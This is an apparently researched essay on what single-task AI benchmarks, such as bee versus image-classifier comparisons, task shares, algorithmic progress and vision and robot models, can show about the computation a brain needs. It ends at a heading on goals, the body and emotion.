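Some bees did much better than the 60% average. Zhang and colleagues list separate scores for two bees, which were right 76% and 85% of the time when they matched familiar samples to completely new pictures by category, though these are only two bees with 34 visits each. If we assume that the bee either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 76% converts to about 74% with five options, almost the same as ResNet-12's score. For such a bee, ResNet-12 is a better match than the four-layer network, and the ratio for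 one picture is 20 instead of 700.

### How bees scan a pattern

Shor's estimate of 20 by 20 pixels assumes that the bees chose from the second chamber, some distance from the pictures. Bumblebees looking at patterns tend to approach one at random and scan it from close up before deciding. The bees in the maze could fly up to a picture before landing, and the experimenters recorded only where they landed. If the bees scanned the pictures from close up, they saw much more detail than Shor assumed.

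*A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) presents a computer model of a bee's visual system, built to study how this scanning helps. The simulated bee flies sideways past a pattern from two centimetres away and sees five overlapping views, each 75 by 75 pixels. Signals pass from 5,625 light receptors through layers of 625 and 250 neurons to 50 neurons in the lobula, the last stage of the optic lobe. Each lobula neuron combines signals from all five views, with delays that make them arrive together, so it responds to an edge at a particular angle moving in a particular direction. A simulated mushroom body then learns from reward and punishment which patterns to choose.

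The lobula neurons developed these preferences without any reward, as the model scanned 100 images of flowers and natural scenes. When the researchers gave the visual system random connections instead, the model could not tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, which was its main test. With the learned connections, its accuracy depended on how it moved:

| How the simulated bee looked at the patterns | Correct choices (50% by chance) |
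|---|---|
| Scanned the lower left corner | At least 98% |
| Scanned the lower half | At least 96% |
| Scanned too fast | 70% |
| Scanned the whole pattern | 60% to 63% |
| Stayed still | 60% |

Real bumblebees also tend to scan the lower part of these patterns. From more than ten centimetres away, the simulated bees could not tell the signs apart.

The model could also learn to distinguish two human faces, as honeybees can. It could still do this with 36 lobula neurons, but not with 16. Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, calls the numbers of neurons needed "staggeringly small" in the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*. However, these numbers exclude the receptors and earlier layers that supply the lobula neurons, and the mushroom body that learns from them. In its assessment of *A neuromorphic model of active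 vision*, the journal eLife also warned that the tests were too incomplete to show that no smaller circuit would work.

MaBouDi and colleagues do not give their model's compute, but the model's size suggests it is low. If each of the 625 neurons connects to each of the 250, there are about 156,000 connections between these layers. One multiplication and one addition per connection for each of the five views comes to about 1.6e6 FLOP. This is less than a tenth of what the four-layer classifier uses on one picture, but the estimate leaves out the mushroom body and the extra work of simulating spikes. Telling two signs apart is also much easier than sorting photographs into categories.

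Scanning makes it harder to decide what a classifier should do to match a bee. If a bee takes five views of each of the five pictures in the maze, a network that did the same would need 25 forward passes, or 2.6e10 FLOP for ResNet-12. This is slightly more than Shor's figure for the bee. A network that received one sharp picture might not need so many views, since a bee scans partly to make up for its poor eyesight.

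The simulated bees failed one test that real bees pass, in which the bee has to learn how the four quarters of a pattern are arranged, each with lines at a different angle. MaBouDi and colleagues think the model would need longer, more flexible scans and a working memory to combine information from the quarters. Either would add computation, so the small amount the model uses is not evidence that everything a bee does with its eyes needs equally little.

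## What a single-task result can and cannot bound

The classifier that Shor compared with honeybees takes about 1e9 FLOP to sort one small photograph, so that much computation is enough to sort such photographs with the classifier's accuracy. Using results like this to estimate how much computation a whole brain needs, or how wastefully it works, requires extra assumptions, which can affect the answer far more than the benchmark result does.

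### Neither a floor nor a ceiling

As before, c(T) is the fewest FLOP/s that any program needs to match the brain on task T, and F is the smallest budget that covers every task the brain can do. If an artificial system matches the brain on T and uses A FLOP/s, then:

c(T) ≤ A, because the system is one program that does the task.

c(T) ≤ F, because F has to cover T along with everything else.

Both lines put a ceiling on c(T), and neither shows whether A is larger or smaller than F.

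Suppose a classifier matches people at naming objects and uses 1e10 FLOP/s, while the best possible program, which nobody has found, would need only 1e7. F could then be anything from 1e7 upwards, so the classifier's 1e10 is neither a lower nor an upper bound on F. F might be 1e8 if the brain's other tasks are also easy for a well-designed program, but it is at least 1e16 if planning a journey needs that much.

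A floor for F would require proof of a floor for c(T), below which no program could do the task. For recognising objects, the obvious candidates are very low. A typical classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture, and handling each number once per picture, at ten pictures a second, takes 1.5e6 operations per second. A program might need even fewer, because it might name the object without looking at every pixel. EfficientNet-B2 uses nearly 7,000 times the 1.5e6 figure, and the true minimum could be anywhere in between.

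A thousand copies of a classifier that names ten pictures a second can name 10,000 pictures a second, but they still can't plan a journey, so their combined 1e13 FLOP/s doesn't indicate how much compute planning would take. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar point about AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The standard economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model separates the share of tasks an AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute.

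### How the task share changes the answer

Estimators use the task share, s, both to scale up from a model to a whole brain and to work out an efficiency ratio, which also needs a separate estimate of the brain's compute, B:

Scaled-up brain estimate = A ÷ s

Efficiency ratio = (s × B) ÷ A

The table uses a model that needs 1e10 FLOP/s and a brain whose neurons and synapses come to 1e15 FLOP/s.

| Task share | Scaled-up brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Efficiency ratio |
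|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1e10 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 1e11 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1e12 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1e13 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 1e15 | 1 |

A smaller share raises the scaled-up estimate and lowers the brain's apparent inefficiency. In every row, the two results multiply to 1e15, the figure from the count, so they are not independent findings. The scaled-up estimate agrees with the count exactly when the efficiency ratio is 1.

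Someone who thinks evolution produced efficient brains can choose a share of 0.001%, and someone who thinks it produced wasteful ones can choose 10%. The measurement of the model's compute is compatible with both, so choosing between them would require knowing the share from another source.

### The generality objection

Shor's comparison assumed that bees use all of their mushroom bodies to sort pictures, a task share of 100%. She thought this assumption probably biased the result against bees more than any other, and she credited Rohin Shah and Carl Shulman with raising the objection. In the comments on her post, which she published as guicost, Shah argued that we should expect a model trained for one task to beat an organism that evolved to do many.

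He gave three reasons. Bees presumably use their eyes for other things, such as detecting movement and judging depth, while the model needs only the features that help it classify. Bees are also probably better at classifying unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as stylised ones. And a bee may recognise the right picture but fly elsewhere because it wants to do something else.

Only the first correction concerns the task share. If bees generalise more widely than the model, the model hasn't matched them on the task and would need more compute for a fair comparison. The human-level factor makes the same correction for people. If bees know more than their landings show, the model would have to score higher than the bees did to match them, which could also take more compute. All three corrections lower the efficiency ratio, but each would need different evidence.

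The evidence for wider generalisation is mixed. One commenter remembered bees as "surprisingly narrow" and bad at abstract shapes. Shor replied that bees are quite good at abstract shapes, citing experiments in which they sorted shapes by symmetry with about 85% accuracy. But she considered this task much easier than the tests used in machine learning, and neither of them had a classifier's score on the same shapes.

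Shah roughly guessed that the objection should change Shor's conclusion by a factor of 50, which lowers her efficiency ratio from 1,000 to 20. This factor is a generality discount, which lowers the ratio to allow for everything the brain can do that the model can't. Dividing by 50 has the same effect as assuming a task share of 2%, since 1,000 × 0.02 is also 20.

But Shah was estimating how much less compute a transformative AI, one able to change the world on a very large scale, would need than a human brain. He expected such an AI to need a broad understanding of the world, though not as broad as a person's. The gap in generality between a person and this AI would then be much smaller than the gap between a bee and a picture classifier.

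His discount therefore compares two shares. Let e be the efficiency ratio when a brain and a model do exactly the same work, and assume it is the same for bees and people. The bee's apparent ratio is e divided by the share of its brain that the picture task uses. The human ratio is e divided by the share of the human brain's work that the AI has to do. The discount is the second share divided by the first:

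50 = share of the human brain's work the AI must do ÷ share of the bee's brain the task uses

The bee's share is 2% and e is 20 if the AI must do everything a person can, but the share falls to 1% and e to 10 if it must do only half. So 2% is the largest share compatible with Shah's guess.

Nobody measured Shah's factor of 50, and it is large enough to reverse the result. Counting the operations of Shor's classifier directly had already reduced her ratio from 1,000 to about 20. Dividing that by 50 gives 0.4, so the bee would use less compute on the task than the classifier.

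### What a task share could mean

A better measurement might not settle the matter, because the task share may not have a definite value. Carlsmith, adapting an analogy from Beckstead, asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He doubts that it is sensible to answer that the fraction is hard to state precisely but surely at least a millionth, and he doesn't think the right answer is a billionth instead. Horses and wheelbarrows both help to move loads, but no part of a horse's leg does what the wheel does.

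Several experts told Carlsmith that it is inaccurate to think of each task as having its own patch of cortex, whose size would be the task share. In mice, for example, the same neurons in V1 respond to pictures and to the animal's own movements, so nobody can sort them into visual neurons and movement neurons.

There are still ways to define a task's share of a region if tasks don't occupy separate patches. It could be the fraction of the region's spikes, or of its signaling energy, that performing the task causes. Carlsmith considers this a loose guide. It could also be the fraction of neurons the region wouldn't need if evolution rebuilt it to do everything except this task, or the fraction it would need if it did only this task. A commenter on Shor's post had this last definition in mind, arguing that if bees only had to do the picture task to survive, evolution would probably have produced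 a design with far fewer neurons.

These definitions can lead to very different shares when tasks use the same features. For example, a region with 100 equal units might do four tasks that all use the same 60 units, which detect edges and textures, and each task might also have 10 units of its own. Removing one task would free 10 units, so its share is 10%. A region that did only that task would need 70 units, so its share is 70%. The shares of the four tasks add up to 40% by one definition and 280% by the other.

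The larger share, 70%, is the right one for scaling up. Suppose each unit's work takes 1e8 FLOP/s and the whole region needs 1e10 FLOP/s. A classifier built for one of the tasks must also detect the edges and textures, so it needs 7e9 FLOP/s. Dividing that by 70% gives the correct total of 1e10 FLOP/s, while dividing it by 10% gives 7e10 FLOP/s, which is seven times too high.

Narrow comparisons are easier to defend if most of the visual cortex's work draws on the same edges and textures, because a classifier then already covers much of what the region does. Classification would account for a large share of the region's computation, so scaling up from the classifier would give a low estimate of the total, and the brain would look less efficient.

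The defence depends on how much of the computation is shared, and there is some evidence that most of it is not. EfficientDet-D7, which locates objects as well as labelling them, uses 300 times as many FLOP per picture as EfficientNet-B2. If labelling and locating used mostly the same features, locating the objects should have added little computation. The networks differ in other ways, so this is a rough test. A better one would add tasks to a single network one at a time and measure how much extra compute each required.

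### Borrowed shares and cautious choices

Shor defended her comparison by applying Carlsmith's shares for the human visual cortex, 0.3% to 10%, to the mushroom bodies, which reduces her ratio of 1,000 to between 3 and 100. The bee is less efficient than the model even at the smallest share, which gave Shor some confidence that the comparison was at least slightly informative.

She also pointed out that Carlsmith's comparison should favour the machine more than hers does. An ordinary classifier only has to recognise a fixed set of labels, while her model had to learn new categories from single examples, which should take more computation.

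This defence works only with her original figure for the classifier. With the recounted figure, the same shares leave open whether the bee or the classifier is more efficient. The shares are also Carlsmith's guesses about a different organ in a different animal. Borrowing them makes the two comparisons consistent but adds no evidence about bees.

Amodei thought image classifiers plausibly do the work of several areas of the visual cortex, but to be careful he suggested comparing them with V1 alone. If a classifier does the work of a larger region, matching it with V1 makes the scaled-up estimate too high, which is a safe error for someone who wants a big enough compute budget. With EfficientNet-B2 at 1e10 FLOP/s, treating the classifier as equal to all of V1 gives 3e11 to 3e12 FLOP/s for the brain, while treating it as equal to the whole visual cortex gives 1e11 to 1e12.

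The choice is conservative about the region but not about how much of the region's work the classifier does. If a classifier does only 1% of V1's work, the estimate should be a hundred times higher, at 3e13 to 3e14. Adding the computation needed to match people fully would raise it further. Carlsmith warns against relying on seemingly conservative bounds here, because nobody has a clear account of what the classifier and the visual cortex have in common.

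The choice has the opposite effect on an efficiency ratio, because assigning the classifier a smaller region lowers the brain's apparent use of compute and so makes the brain look more efficient. Someone could call this cautious too when arguing that brains are wasteful, but not when arguing that they are efficient.

Another defence is that a useful AI may not need an animal's full range of abilities. Chess programs beat every human player without being able to see, walk or hold a conversation. If a program for scientific research could be equally specialised, comparing models with brains on single tasks would be more relevant to forecasting AI than the generality objection implies.

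This argument concerns which tasks matter and leaves F unchanged. Dropping tasks saves compute only if the most demanding task is among them, because that task determines how much compute is needed. An AI that only writes proofs might need far less than F if the hardest thing a brain does is controlling a body, but dropping the other tasks saves nothing if the hardest thing is the kind of reasoning that research requires. A score at classifying photographs doesn't show which is the case.

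### Tasks that brains did not evolve to do

One FLOP is enough to add two six-digit numbers. A person takes a couple of seconds to add them, and at Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain does the equivalent of 2e15 FLOP in that time. Shor used this example to show why a task has to be relevant. By this measure, people are a few quadrillion times less efficient than a desktop computer, but that ratio doesn't help estimate how much compute a transformative AI would need.

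The upper bound from this example is still correct, because one FLOP every two seconds, or 0.5 FLOP/s, is enough to add numbers as fast as a person. The error comes from scaling it up to the whole brain. If addition used 10% of the brain, the whole brain would need only 5 FLOP/s. For the scaled estimate to reach 1e15 FLOP/s, addition would have to use 5e-16 of the brain. A human brain has at most about 1e15 synapses, so this share is at most about half a synapse.

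The method assumes that the rest of the brain's work would be as easy for a computer as this task is, so no sensible task share can correct the estimate. That assumption fails badly for arithmetic, which computers do with dedicated circuits and people do with neurons that evolved for other purposes. Board games have the same problem. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the neural resources people use for noughts and crosses, chess and Go have any simple relation to the computation a program needs to play as well as they do.

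Object recognition is a fairer test than arithmetic, but benchmarks for it are still partly artificial. ImageNet's labels, for example, include dog breeds that Carlsmith can't name. Arithmetic shows that the error in a single-task estimate can reach many powers of ten, and there is no agreed way to measure how far a benchmark is from what brains evolved to do.

### Christiano's near-optimal task

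Christiano expected the brain to do at least one demanding task almost as efficiently as possible. If someone could identify that task, it would supply the missing floor. Suppose it uses a fraction u of the brain's compute, B, and the brain uses k times as much on it as the best program would. Then:

F ≥ c(T) = (u × B) ÷ k

With B at 1e15 FLOP/s, u at one half and k at 100, F would be at least 5e12.

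According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, Christiano thought most algorithms do reasonably well on some family of inputs, even if they do badly on others. Near-optimal methods could therefore be quite rare and still appear in at least one of the brain's many tasks.

His examples come from computers, where a good algorithm makes good use of the hardware because its steps are the machine's basic operations. Each step a person follows can take a huge number of the brain's basic operations, so a method with few steps can still be extremely wasteful of computation. Someone who sorts a pack of cards by a good method makes close to the fewest possible comparisons, but each comparison may occupy much of the brain for a second. That could be around 1e15 FLOP, while a computer needs one or two operations.

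The task would therefore have to be one in which the neurons themselves work efficiently. Seeing or controlling movement seems more likely to qualify than anything people do by following explicit steps. The floor also depends on B. If counting spikes through synapses overstates what the brain computes, as counting transistors does for a V100, the true k is larger and the floor is lower.

Benchmarks could provide weak evidence that the brain does a task with close to the least compute possible if engineers worked for years to reduce the compute for that task and made no further progress once they reached the brain's level. The compute needed for image classification was still falling when researchers measured it.

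### How better algorithms change the estimates

AlexNet brought deep learning to prominence in 2012, when it beat its rivals in the ImageNet contest by about 11 percentage points (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months (*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, 2020). Over the same period, hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient.

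*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fits a formula relating the accuracy of published ImageNet models to training compute, the number of training images and the year. It estimates that better algorithms halve the required compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. It also shows that the rate Hernandez and Brown found could vary about tenfold depending on the target accuracy. Progress looks slower with an easy target, which early models could reach with a little more compute, than with a hard one, which might have required almost unlimited compute.

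These are rates for training, while comparisons with brains mostly use the compute needed to run a trained model. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) reports that models that set accuracy records usually need a huge number of FLOP per picture, but that within a couple of years other models reach similar accuracy with far fewer. AlexNet took 1.42e9 FLOP per picture, and EfficientNet-B2 is much more accurate with roughly the same amount.

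In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) give newer figures for the cost of running language models. They combined test results with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, whose prices should be close to the cost of the hardware, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold per year.

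Suppose someone scales up from a benchmark and gets 1e13 FLOP/s for the human brain. Five years later, they repeat the calculation with the system that reaches the same score with the least computation. The table shows the result at each rate, assuming that training rates also apply to running a model.

| Source of the rate | Halving time | Fall over five years | New brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
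| Erdil and Besiroglu, fastest | 4 months | 33,000-fold | 3e8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7.6 months | 240-fold | 4e10 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, central | 9 months | 100-fold | 1e11 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 13-fold | 7e11 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, slowest | 25 months | 5-fold | 2e12 |

Brains did not change in those five years, but the ratio of a model's efficiency to a brain's would rise by the same factors. At the central rate, a brain that looked 20 times less efficient than a model would look 2,000 times less efficient.

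The estimate rises instead if the person uses the best system available each time. EfficientNet-L2, a later and more accurate classifier, takes 1.04e12 FLOP per picture. That is over 700 times as many as AlexNet, so the brain estimate would rise by the same factor if the task share stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year while the price of reaching any fixed score fell. An estimate therefore depends on when someone made it and on whether they chose the most capable system or the adequate one that needed the least computation.

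Correcting an old estimate for this drift is hard because the rates are uncertain. Tadepalli reports that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Even within one test, the rate depends on the score. On the science questions Gundlach and colleagues used, the price of a top-band score fell by a factor of 31 per year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest band.

The falling figures are still useful as bounds on the task. Each system that uses less computation lowers the known upper bound on c(T), and the fact that the bound has fallen so often suggests that today's systems are not at the minimum either. But this holds only if the new system can do the same task. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the inference from better ImageNet scores to better image classification in general as valid only under certain conditions. If a small network matches an old score by fitting ImageNet's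 photographs more closely, it lowers the bound for reaching that score on ImageNet, but not for recognising objects as people do.

### What a real upper bound would take

A set of benchmarks can put an upper bound on F only if it covers everything the brain does and, on each task, an artificial system matches the brain across the full range of conditions in which people can do it. If the tasks happen at different times, one computer can run the systems in turn, and it needs only enough computing power for the most demanding one. If they happen together, as when a driver talks while steering, the computing power needed for each has to be added.

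Suppose seeing takes 1e12 FLOP/s, understanding speech 1e11, controlling the body 1e13 and planning 1e14, and that these are all the brain's tasks. A brain that did them one at a time would need 1e14 FLOP/s, and one that did them all at once would need 1.11e14, or 11% more. The total can never exceed the largest single requirement multiplied by the number of tasks done at once, so a handful of simultaneous tasks makes less difference to the estimate than most of the other uncertainties.

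Leaving out a task can matter much more. Without planning, the total in this example would be 1.11e13, which is ten times too low, and the error wouldn't be visible from the other three results. The systems must also work together. A driver told to turn left at the red barn has to connect the words with the view. If separate systems for speech and sight can't do this, combining them is a further task that requires its own computation.

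Testing several abilities is therefore better than testing one, but it gives an upper bound on the brain's computation only if the tests cover all the brain's abilities. Drexler compared systems for vision, speech and translation with the parts of the brain he thought did similar work. According to Carlsmith, he found that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s had 10 to 1,000 times the brain's capacity by these measures, which implies 1e12 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the brain. Each comparison relies on a guess about how much of the brain the task uses, and AI systems could already do all of these tasks well by 2019. If the tasks that engineers automate first tend to need the least compute, the estimates will be too low however many of them agree.

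No fixed list of tests could be complete, because people can learn tasks that nobody has invented yet. To put an upper bound on F, we would need a system that learns new tasks as well as people do, with the compute for learning included in its budget. We could then use its FLOP/s as the bound without estimating a task share to scale it up.

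## Adding the functions a benchmark leaves out

To add a missing function to an estimate, researchers have to specify what the brain does and find an artificial system that does the same thing with a known amount of computation. Such systems now exist for much of vision and speech and for some kinds of movement, but almost none exist for emotion.

Most of the newer systems are transformers, networks that cut their input into pieces and process all the pieces with the same parameters. The pieces can be patches of an image or fragments of words (tokens). A transformer uses about two FLOP per parameter for each piece, one to multiply and one to add. This rule omits the computation needed to compare the pieces with one another, so the FLOP estimates below are somewhat low.

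### The rest of vision

The vision scientist Kate Storrs thought that naming the main object in a picture is "a tiny portion" of what the visual system can do, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020). She thought vision mainly produces a description of a three-dimensional space that a person can move through, including the materials, positions and uses of the objects in it. She guessed that people recognise the objects only after building this description. She also doubted that a count of categories could capture human recognition. People who see a new chair immediately recognise it as a chair, but they also notice dozens of things that distinguish it from other chairs, and they can sort chairs by whichever of these matters at the moment.

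Besides resolution, eye movements and motion, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* listed two more things that the classifier CoAtNet-7 leaves out: building something like a 3D model, and keeping track of objects that pass out of sight. Its author thought that no program came close to people at any of these.

People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, and they move their eyes about three times a second. The visual field is roughly 200 degrees wide and 130 high, so an image of all of it at the sharpness of the centre, about 60 pixels per degree, would have 94 million pixels. That is nearly 2,000 times as much input as a typical classifier takes. The optic nerve has only about seven times as many fibres as the classifier has inputs. Moving the eyes therefore saves a lot of computation, but the brain must then combine the glimpses.

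VGGT, a network that researchers at Oxford University and Meta presented in 2025, does something similar. It takes between one and several hundred photographs of a scene and works out where the camera was for each, how far away every point is, and how points move between pictures. It has about 1.2 billion parameters and cuts an image of 518 by 518 pixels into 1,369 patches:

2 × 1.2e9 parameters × 1,369 patches = 3.3e12 FLOP per image

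At three images a second, to match the eye movements, this comes to 1e13 FLOP/s.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, may be the closest match for motion and hidden objects. Meta trained it by masking parts of videos and having it predict a summary of the missing parts. Its main network has about a billion parameters and turns each pair of frames into 256 patches. At ten frames a second, it processes 1,280 patches a second, which takes about 2.6e12 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's example from 2020, the object detector EfficientDet-D7, would take about the same, 3e12 FLOP/s, at ten images a second.

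VGGT and V-JEPA 2 together use about 1.3e13 FLOP/s, over 1,000 times as much as EfficientNet-B2 uses to label ten pictures a second. They perform most of the listed functions that the classifier leaves out, so they are a more reasonable match for the whole visual cortex. If the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, scaling up by neuron count gives 1.3e14 to 1.3e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is close to Carlsmith's central figure, and it doesn't require guessing how much of the visual cortex is used for labelling. It still assumes that the two networks do everything the visual cortex does, and do it as well as people do. They may fall well short, because neither takes in as much detail as the optic nerve carries, and V-JEPA 2 predicts only a few seconds of video at a time.

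Recordings of brain activity also suggest that image networks leave out some of what the visual system does. Jozwik and colleagues (2023) compared such networks with activity in the human visual system over the first fraction of a second after a picture appears. The networks explained the early activity in lower areas best. In higher areas, from about 146 milliseconds, features that people can easily name, such as an object's parts and basic category, explained the activity better than the networks did.

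### Movement signals in the visual cortex

An inventory of visual functions would still not cover everything the visual cortex does. In *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 11,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice. The mice ran on a ball, in the dark or in front of a grey screen, while an infrared camera filmed their faces. The neurons were active in complex patterns even though the mice had nothing to look at, and the researchers could partly predict this activity from the videos. Sixteen numbers describing the movements of the face accounted for 31% of the activity that was reliable enough to predict, compared with 17% for running speed, whisking and pupil size.

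When the researchers showed the mice pictures, the same neurons responded to both the pictures and the movements. The two signals could still be separated because they formed different patterns across the population and overlapped almost only in the overall level of activity. A simple classifier using only the picture patterns was about 90% accurate at identifying which of 32 pictures a mouse was seeing. Recordings from three more mice also showed movement signals in the frontal cortex, hippocampus, thalamus and midbrain.

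*Facemap*, a later study of mouse faces and neural activity, calls the role of these signals poorly understood. Stringer and colleagues suggest that an animal has to combine what it sees with what it is doing to choose its next action, and that the mixing starts early. But *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* found that although 47% of neurons in the mouse visual cortex were active when the mouse fidgeted, fidgets did not change how the neurons responded to pictures.

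Adding such a signal to a model would take little computation. Suppose human V1 has 3e8 neurons and each receives a weighted sum of 16 movement signals. Stringer and colleagues found that activity followed movement over about a second, so one update per second might be enough. That takes 3e8 × 16 × 2 = 1e10 FLOP/s. If V1 has 0.3% of the brain's neurons and gets the same share of a 1e15 FLOP/s budget, the signal would use about 0.3% of V1's share. Computing the movement signals themselves could take more, but that happens outside V1.

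The mouse result may not apply to people. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, filmed the faces and bodies of two macaques while recording 900 units, mostly single neurons or small groups of them, in V1 and neighbouring areas. When the monkeys could look around freely, their movements helped to predict the activity of 67% of the units. When they stared at a dot, so that the researchers knew what image fell on the retina, their movements helped to predict the activity of only 5%, even though they still fidgeted. Most of the apparent movement signal therefore came from eye movements and blinks, which change what the eye sees. Shifting a monkey's attention to a different part of the screen had about ten times as much effect on the neurons as its movements did.

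The task share depends on the species. In mice, a picture-sorting program leaves out a large part of what drives the visual cortex. In macaques, whose visual system is more like ours, less of this area's activity comes from sources other than vision. The objection that V1 does many unrelated jobs is therefore weaker for primates. However, Storrs cautioned that 20% to 30% of V1 neurons don't seem to respond to pictures.

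### Position and prediction

Saleem, Diamanti and colleagues (2018), in *Coherent encoding of subjective spatial position in visual cortex and hippocampus*, tested whether V1 also responds to where an animal is. Mice ran on a treadmill through a virtual corridor in which the same two landmarks appeared twice, 40 centimetres apart. A neuron that responded only to the image should have been equally active at both places. Among 2,422 neurons that were active there, the typical response at the less preferred place was 61% of the response at the preferred one, compared with 97% in a simulation of purely visual neurons. In two other mice, the researchers made the two stretches pixel-for-pixel identical and got 62%, so a glimpse of the corridor's end wall could not explain the difference. Running speed and rewards couldn't explain it either.

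The researchers then recorded from V1 and the hippocampus at once while mice licked a spout at a particular place for water. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, contains neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular place. When a mouse licked too early or too late, activity in both regions corresponded to the right place. V1 activity therefore followed where the mouse believed it was. A 2026 abstract, *Spatial Navigation Engages a Distributed Neural Representation*, reports a similar experiment with over 20,000 neurons, in which most of the recorded regions distinguished two identical halves of a corridor. The effect was strongest in areas for movement and touch, and in the midbrain.

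V1 also fills in things that the eye never saw. If a striped pattern appears in one place and then in another at a different angle, people see it move and rotate between the two. Chong, Familiar and Shim (2016), in *Reconstructing Representations of Dynamic Visual Objects in Early Visual Cortex*, scanned people's brains during this illusion. From activity in the part of V1 that corresponds to the path, they reconstructed the angle halfway between the two, which had never appeared on the screen. The signal was absent when both patterns appeared at once and when people only imagined the motion. In another scanning study, *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, people saw only part of a sequence of positions. Activity rose in the parts of V1 that correspond to the positions that would normally come next, but not in the neighbouring area V2.

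A classifier that treats every picture separately doesn't need any of this, but a network that predicts the hidden parts of a video, such as V-JEPA 2, does something comparable. This is a reason to base the estimate for V1 on V-JEPA 2's computation, even though naming an object takes hundreds of times less.

### Learning and memory

Neurons in the visual cortex change with experience, while a classifier's parameters stay fixed after training. If a network used the usual training method to keep learning from everything it processed, it would need two or three times as much computation as it does without learning. That increase is small by the standards of these estimates, but it covers only the computation for the updates. Nobody has shown that a network updated this way can learn from as few examples as a person or a bee can.

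Henry Molaison's case showed that parts of memory can fail separately. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterward he could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him, yet he improved from day to day at drawing while looking in a mirror. *Development of Spatial Memory* credits his case with revealing how important the hippocampus is for memories of facts and events. A program with only one kind of learning would leave out either memory for events or the learning of skills.

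Looking up a memory takes little arithmetic. If a computer describes each of a million past events with 1,000 numbers, comparing the present moment with all of them takes 2e9 FLOP. The much larger requirement is storage, which a figure in FLOP/s leaves out. Deciding which events to keep may also be harder than finding them later.

### Finding the way

Besides the neurons that respond to one place, mammals have grid cells, which are active when the animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced points. Carlsmith cites two 2018 studies in which artificial networks developed similar patterns of activity when researchers trained them to navigate, but he does not estimate how much computation the networks use.

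Insect navigation allows a rough estimate of how much computation an omitted function needs. A honeybee looking for food flies a winding route and then returns to the hive in a nearly straight line, so it must keep a running total of the distances and directions it has flown. Stone and colleagues (2017), in *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, reproduced this with a model of about 100 neurons based on the anatomy of the central complex, a region in the middle of the brain. Even if every neuron connected to every other and the model ran 100 times a second, it would take 100 × 100 × 2 × 100 = 2e6 FLOP/s. Shor's estimate for the entire bee brain was 1.3e10 FLOP/s, over 6,000 times more. Recognising landmarks would add to the model's total, and takes a similar amount of computation to classifying images.

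Honeybees also tell one another where food is. A returning bee runs in a straight line on the comb while waggling its body. The angle of the run gives the food's direction relative to the sun, and its length gives the distance. Bees learn part of this dance. Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Social signal learning of the waggle dance in honey bees*, raised colonies in which no bee had ever followed an experienced dancer. The bees' first dances were disordered. With practice they gave the direction more accurately, but they never corrected their distance errors. The message contains only two main numbers, so encoding it should need very little arithmetic, though following a moving dancer in a dark hive may need much more.

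Parts of insect brains also handle more than one function, according to *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila*, a study of fruit flies. Cells in the fly's visual system carry information about how the fly is walking, even when it has nothing to see, and walking changes activity across most of the brain. If bees are similar, their optic lobes and mushroom bodies do more than process images, as Rohin Shah suspected when he objected to Shor's comparison.

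### Moving a body

The brain has to keep a body upright and adjust hundreds of muscles to changing loads. Carlsmith mentions a simulated rodent from 2020 whose network learned to make it run, leap, rear and right itself. The simulation could be compared with a real animal, but robots now give better estimates of the computation needed to control a body.

The company Physical Intelligence released the network π0 for general use in 2025. It folds laundry and clears tables with robot arms. It looks at up to three camera images, which it cuts into 768 patches, and reads a short instruction. It then produces the next 50 movements, and for most robots it makes a new plan twice a second:

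| Part of π0 | Calculation | FLOP per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 2 × 4e8 parameters × 768 patches | 6e11 |
| Main network | 2 × 2e9 parameters × 820 patches and tokens | 3.3e12 |
| Movement network | 2 × 3e8 parameters × 50 movements × 10 passes | 3e11 |

π0 uses a total of 4.2e12 FLOP per plan, or 8.4e12 FLOP/s. More than 90% of that is for processing the camera images and the instruction. Producing the movements takes about 6e11 FLOP/s. π0 is much clumsier than a person and usually controls two arms with simple grippers, so these figures are not estimates of the computation needed for human dexterity, let alone for walking at the same time.

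### Goals, the body and emotion

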